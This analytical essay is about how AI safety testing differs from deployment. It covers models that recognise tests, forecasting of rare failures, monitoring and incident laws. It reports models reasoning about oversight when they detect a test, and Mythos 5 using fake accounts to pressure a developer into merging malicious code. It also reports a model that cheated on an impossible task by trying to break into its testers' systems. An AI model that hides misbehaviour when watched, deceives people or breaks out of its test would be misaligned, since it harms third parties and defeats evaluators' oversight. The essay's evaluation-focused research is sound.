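Ordinary tests are easy for a model to recognize. Williams and colleagues showed GPT-5.2 records of its own runs and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. It classified at least 98.9% of records in every group of ordinary tests as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations. Its clues included exam-style questions and requests to create a file called "solution.py". In tests of alignment, the model also reasoned about the oversight process in 62% to 76% of runs, compared with 0.12% of real conversations. The rates for simulated conversations were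 within a factor of 2.6 of those for real conversations.

If a model can recognise a test, the test may understate how often it misbehaves. Suppose a model recognises the test in 90% of runs and behaves perfectly in those, but misbehaves in 5% of the others. The measured rate will be 0.5%. If the model never mistakes real use for a test, the rate there will be 5%, ten times as high. More runs of the same test would make the 0.5% estimate more precise but would not bring it closer to 5%.

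XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic both found Mythos 5 to be the most aggressive model they tested, but disagree about why newer models behaved better. Developers may have trained the newer models better, or the models may have recognised that they were being tested. Only better training would be a reason for confidence in the newer models. Testers could investigate by adding and removing clues that the exercise is a test. If a model behaves worse as the clues disappear, recognition accounts for at least part of the improvement.

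Testers often detect that a model has recognized a test by reading the reasoning it writes while it works. This method may become less reliable. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that let people monitor AI agents are weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected.

### Test the version that people will use

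New Zealand's gorse pod moth attacked unexpected plants partly because researchers had tested English moths but the released stock also included Portuguese ones. Testing the version of an AI agent that will be released means testing the final model with the same instructions, tools, permissions and safeguards that customers will have.

Small differences in the surrounding software can matter a lot. Williams and colleagues' worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was for the calculator trick. They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high.

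To find out why, they had GPT-5.4 rewrite replies in its own conversations. The test then used the right model and conversations, but its software still differed from the software that served customers. This difference caused most of the largest forecasting errors. Without it, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

Some tests differ from the released product on purpose. In AISI's hacking exercise and in the four break-ins that Anthropic disclosed, the models ran without their usual safeguards against hacking. Removing the safeguards is a reasonable way to find out what a model can do, but it doesn't show how the model behaves with them on. To learn both, testers have to run the exercise with the safeguards on as well.

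Unlike insect researchers, AI developers can make an exact copy of the version they tested, but the conditions it works in soon change. Williams and colleagues found that, for the typical kind of misbehaviour, the rate varied more during one model's time in service than between that model and the next. Changes to the model's instructions and to what people asked of it may explain some of this variation. A developer should therefore repeat its tests after a major change to an agent's instructions or tools, even if the model is the same.

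### Set pass marks from field outcomes

Researchers in New Zealand set their risk threshold for weed agents by comparing laboratory scores with attacks in the field. An AI developer could similarly record the rate of misbehaviour it expects, measure the actual rate after release, and change the pass mark if its forecasts are consistently too high or too low.

Williams and colleagues made and checked such forecasts for GPT-5.4, covering 20 kinds of misbehaviour, including forbidden content and deceiving users about tool use. They fixed the forecasts before looking at the real rates, although they had updated the method after the model's release. They then compared the simulation with two simpler forecasts, one based on the challenging prompts and one that assumed the previous model's rates would continue.

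| Simpler forecast | Kinds of misbehaviour compared | Simulation more accurate for |
|---|---|---|
| Based on challenging prompts | 9 | 6 |
| Same rate as the previous model | 20 | 11 |
| Same rate as the previous model, where the real rate changed by a factor of 1.5 or more | 11 | 8 |

Overall, the simulation did no better than assuming no change, which is a good reason to take base rates for a new AI model from the model before it. But the simulation did better when the rate was about to change, which is when developers most need a warning.

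These results apply to chat. The forecasts did not cover business customers or Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, so the results are weaker evidence about agents that take many actions with tools.

A pass mark also needs a clear definition, because a threshold gives little warning if informed people can disagree about whether a model has reached it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) considered whether Anthropic's models might cause a catastrophe by automating AI research. METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk from its July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

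Failing to meet a threshold must also have consequences. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes a dispute over Anthropic's decision to drop its commitment to slow down or stop unilaterally if it could not provide enough assurance about risk. Nathan Calvin criticised the change, while Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, defended it as necessary for flexibility. Some flexibility is sensible while thresholds are provisional, but a threshold does little to restrain a developer that can change the consequences after seeing the result.

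Testers cannot responsibly copy the New Zealand method for the most severe AI harms, because they would have to wait for several catastrophes to find out where the pass mark should have been. Researchers in New Zealand could wait for insects to attack plants because most of the attacks were mild.

### Forecast failures too rare to appear in tests

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, offer a way to estimate the risk of failures that a small test would miss. A single reply either contains the unwanted behaviour or doesn't, but researchers can estimate the chance of a bad reply by putting the same question to the model many times or by reading the probabilities it assigns to each word. That chance may be above zero even if the first reply was safe.

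The method measures this chance for each question in a test set, takes the ten highest values and extends their trend. If Q(n) is the chance of a bad reply to the worst question in every n, the trend follows

−ln Q(n) = C × n^(−k)

where the ten highest values determine C and k. In an invented example, the worst question in 100 draws a bad reply 0.01% of the time and the worst in 1,000 does so 0.1% of the time. Each tenfold increase in n then multiplies −ln Q(n) by 0.75.

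| Number of questions | Chance of a bad reply to the worst one |
|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | 0.01% |
| 1,000 (measured) | 0.1% |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 0.6% |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 2.1% |
| 1,000,000 (forecast) | 5.4% |

A developer who tested only 1,000 questions might conclude that none was very dangerous, but the worst of a million would succeed about once in 18 attempts.

Jones and colleagues tested their forecasts on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information. When they used 900 questions to predict the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten. They also gave the model 100,000 sets of standing instructions, such as to act as a health assistant, and measured how often it chose options that would increase its power or keep it running. Forecasts of the highest probability were off by an average of five percentage points, compared with 12 for a simpler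 statistical method. These were multiple-choice questions, and a model's answers might not match what it does with real tools.

The forecasts assume that the test questions and the real ones come from the same source. Jones and colleagues did not study what happens when the sources differ.

Later work has checked parts of this approach. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) uses 30% of its 7,725 queries for testing and the other 70% to stand in for deployment. It reports that estimates from the test queries can model the risk in the deployment queries. Both groups came from the same collection, so the study does not test whether the estimates hold when people ask different things. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) describes training a model so that its worst failures are easier to forecast. Such a model could still be dangerous, but its developer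 would have better warning.

*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) points out that underestimating a risk can hide a real failure, while overestimating it can cause false alarms or send auditors to the wrong place. For the misuse questions, Jones and colleagues' method underestimated the highest risk in 34% of forecasts, compared with 72% for the simpler method.

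Williams and colleagues ran a harder test by checking their forecasts against real conversations, but only for behaviour common enough to count. Neither kind of study shows that anyone can forecast a one-in-a-billion failure in an agent with live tools.

### Monitor systematically before calling harm rare

Surveyors in New Zealand found non-target attack at a higher rate than the worldwide record shows. A developer that has received few complaints about an agent should similarly search for problems, including in runs that raised no alarm, before concluding that problems are rare.

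Preparing material for outside reviewers can improve such a search. Anthropic discovered the gap in its first scan for break-ins while assembling transcripts to share with METR.

Developers also need to know how much their monitors miss. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes testing an automatic cheating monitor on examples people had identified by hand. It treats the monitor's counts as minimums because some cheating may go undetected. If a monitor catches 60% of known examples and flags 30 runs in 10,000, and all its alarms are correct, a better estimate is 30 ÷ 0.6, or 50 in 10,000. Even that may be too low, since people probably find the more obvious examples by hand.

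METR's review of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report shows how a reassuring conclusion can rest on weak evidence. Anthropic had argued that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low as of July. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) thought this was probably right, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training.

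The reviewers called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. If the models' limited abilities are the main reason for thinking the risk is low, the conclusion may not hold for the next, more capable model.

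METR's review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither, and METR changed none of its conclusions while Anthropic checked it.

Giving evaluators more access does not always give the public more evidence. Anthropic shared extensive private data for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but then redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping other AI developers. METR could publish its main conclusions, but readers cannot check most of the best evidence for them.

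Reviews that cover several companies would make rates easier to compare. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) was a pilot of this kind and covered the risks from AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used internally.

In principle, AI agents are easier to monitor than insects, because a developer can search the record of every run on its servers, whereas botanists can't inspect every plant. The developer loses this advantage when people run a model with published weights on their own computers.

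### What incident reports and audits could add

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that could provide more data from real use. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026) describes the reporting rules in California and New York, and *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (Morrison Foerster, 2026) covers the Illinois audits.

| State | Law | Duty for large frontier developers | Start |
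|---|---|---|---|
| California | SB 53 | Report critical safety incidents within 15 days | January 2026 |
| New York | RAISE Act | Report critical safety incidents within 72 hours | January 2027 |
| Illinois | SB 315 | Annual independent audits | 2028 |

New York's rules apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Fines for a first violation can reach $1 million. California also protects whistleblowers, who may reveal incidents that a company has missed or failed to report.

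These reports will probably cover only a small share of cases where agents exceed their intended reach. SB 53 defines a critical safety incident mainly in terms of death, injury and catastrophic risk, so the false police tip would almost certainly not qualify. A weed catalogue with such a high threshold might include the cactus moth but would omit nearly every other attack.

Incident reports also omit the total number of runs, so readers can't calculate how often incidents occur. Regulators could ask developers to state how many runs took place in each reporting period and how many of those they monitored.

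The Illinois audits could be more useful for estimating rates if auditors draw their own random samples of runs and measure how many problems the developer's monitors miss. An audit that only confirms a company followed its written procedures would add much less.

### Treat the test as a possible release

The rabbit virus escaped from its trial on Wardang Island before Australia had decided whether to release it. AI agents have also affected the outside world during tests. XenoSpectrum reports that in AISI's hacking exercise, Mythos 5 used fake accounts to pressure a real software developer to approve malicious code.

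In another hacking test, AISI made a configuration mistake that left the task impossible. The model kept trying to cheat. It wrote and ran code on an outside internet service to try to get into AISI's testing systems, which set off a security alert. AISI found no damage or leaked information.

After the Mythos 5 incident, AISI paused its riskiest hacking tests. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes how the institute then tightened control of internet access, began monitoring tests as they ran, and reconsidered how it designs tests and their environments. AISI had resumed most of its testing by October 1.

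Anthropic attributed both its own break-ins and the AISI incident to poor operational security and to two faults in the models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to cause harm to complete a narrow task. Better containment can limit the damage from those faults during a test, but unless they are fixed, the model will still have them when it is deployed.

Developers may also need these precautions well before a public launch. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) warns that risks now emerge during development. An unreleased agent with access to a company's real systems can do harm, so its developer should review containment before giving it that access.

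A sealed test is safer but less realistic, and a model may recognise it as a test more easily. Williams and colleagues tried to avoid this problem by having a second AI model imitate real tools' responses. They used about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI staff. A third model received a real continuation and a simulated one and had to identify which was real.

With the basic simulator, the judge chose the simulated version 11.6% of the time. When the simulator also had the original session, a copy of the code, past tool responses and read-only access to network services, the figure rose to 49.5%, close to chance. That is encouraging, but the tested model may still notice differences that the judge misses. Even read-only access creates a route to the outside that engineers must secure.

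An AI agent can be harder to contain than the virus because it can search for gaps in the barrier and try different ways through. But engineers can cut an AI test's internet connection at once, while nobody could retrieve the flies that probably carried the virus to the mainland.

### Would strict testing block useful systems?

Strict tests would probably have kept out several insects that controlled serious weeds with little harm. Similar tests for AI could also delay useful systems. Mowshowitz reports that Amodei listed the delay of Mythos among the steps Anthropic took for safety at a cost to its business. Users also miss out on the system's benefits during a delay.

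This is a strong objection to failing every model that misbehaves once. That rule would have blocked all the models listed earlier that Gray Swan tested, including the one that cheated in only 0.8% of runs. As with insects, the pass mark should depend on the possible harm and benefit.

The objection is weaker against most of the practices described here. Testing the right version, containing the tests and monitoring after release take time and money, but they do not by themselves rule out any system. More realistic tests could also lead developers to hold back fewer safe systems.

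AI developers can also release a system in stages, which is rarely possible with an insect that spreads by itself. In the invented example above, a fault that occurred once in every 10,000 runs caused 500 incidents a day across five million daily runs. If the developer first offered the model to 1% of its customers, it would expect about five incidents a day. That is enough to discover the fault quickly while avoiding most of the harm.

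A staged release is much less useful for very rare failures. If a fault appears once in 100 million runs, the 1% trial would produce an incident about once every five and a half years, while full use would produce one every 20 days. A developer also can't stage the release of a model whose weights it publishes, since anyone can copy them on the first day. The case for strict tests before release is therefore strongest for models with published weights and for failures that would do severe, irreversible harm the first time they happened.
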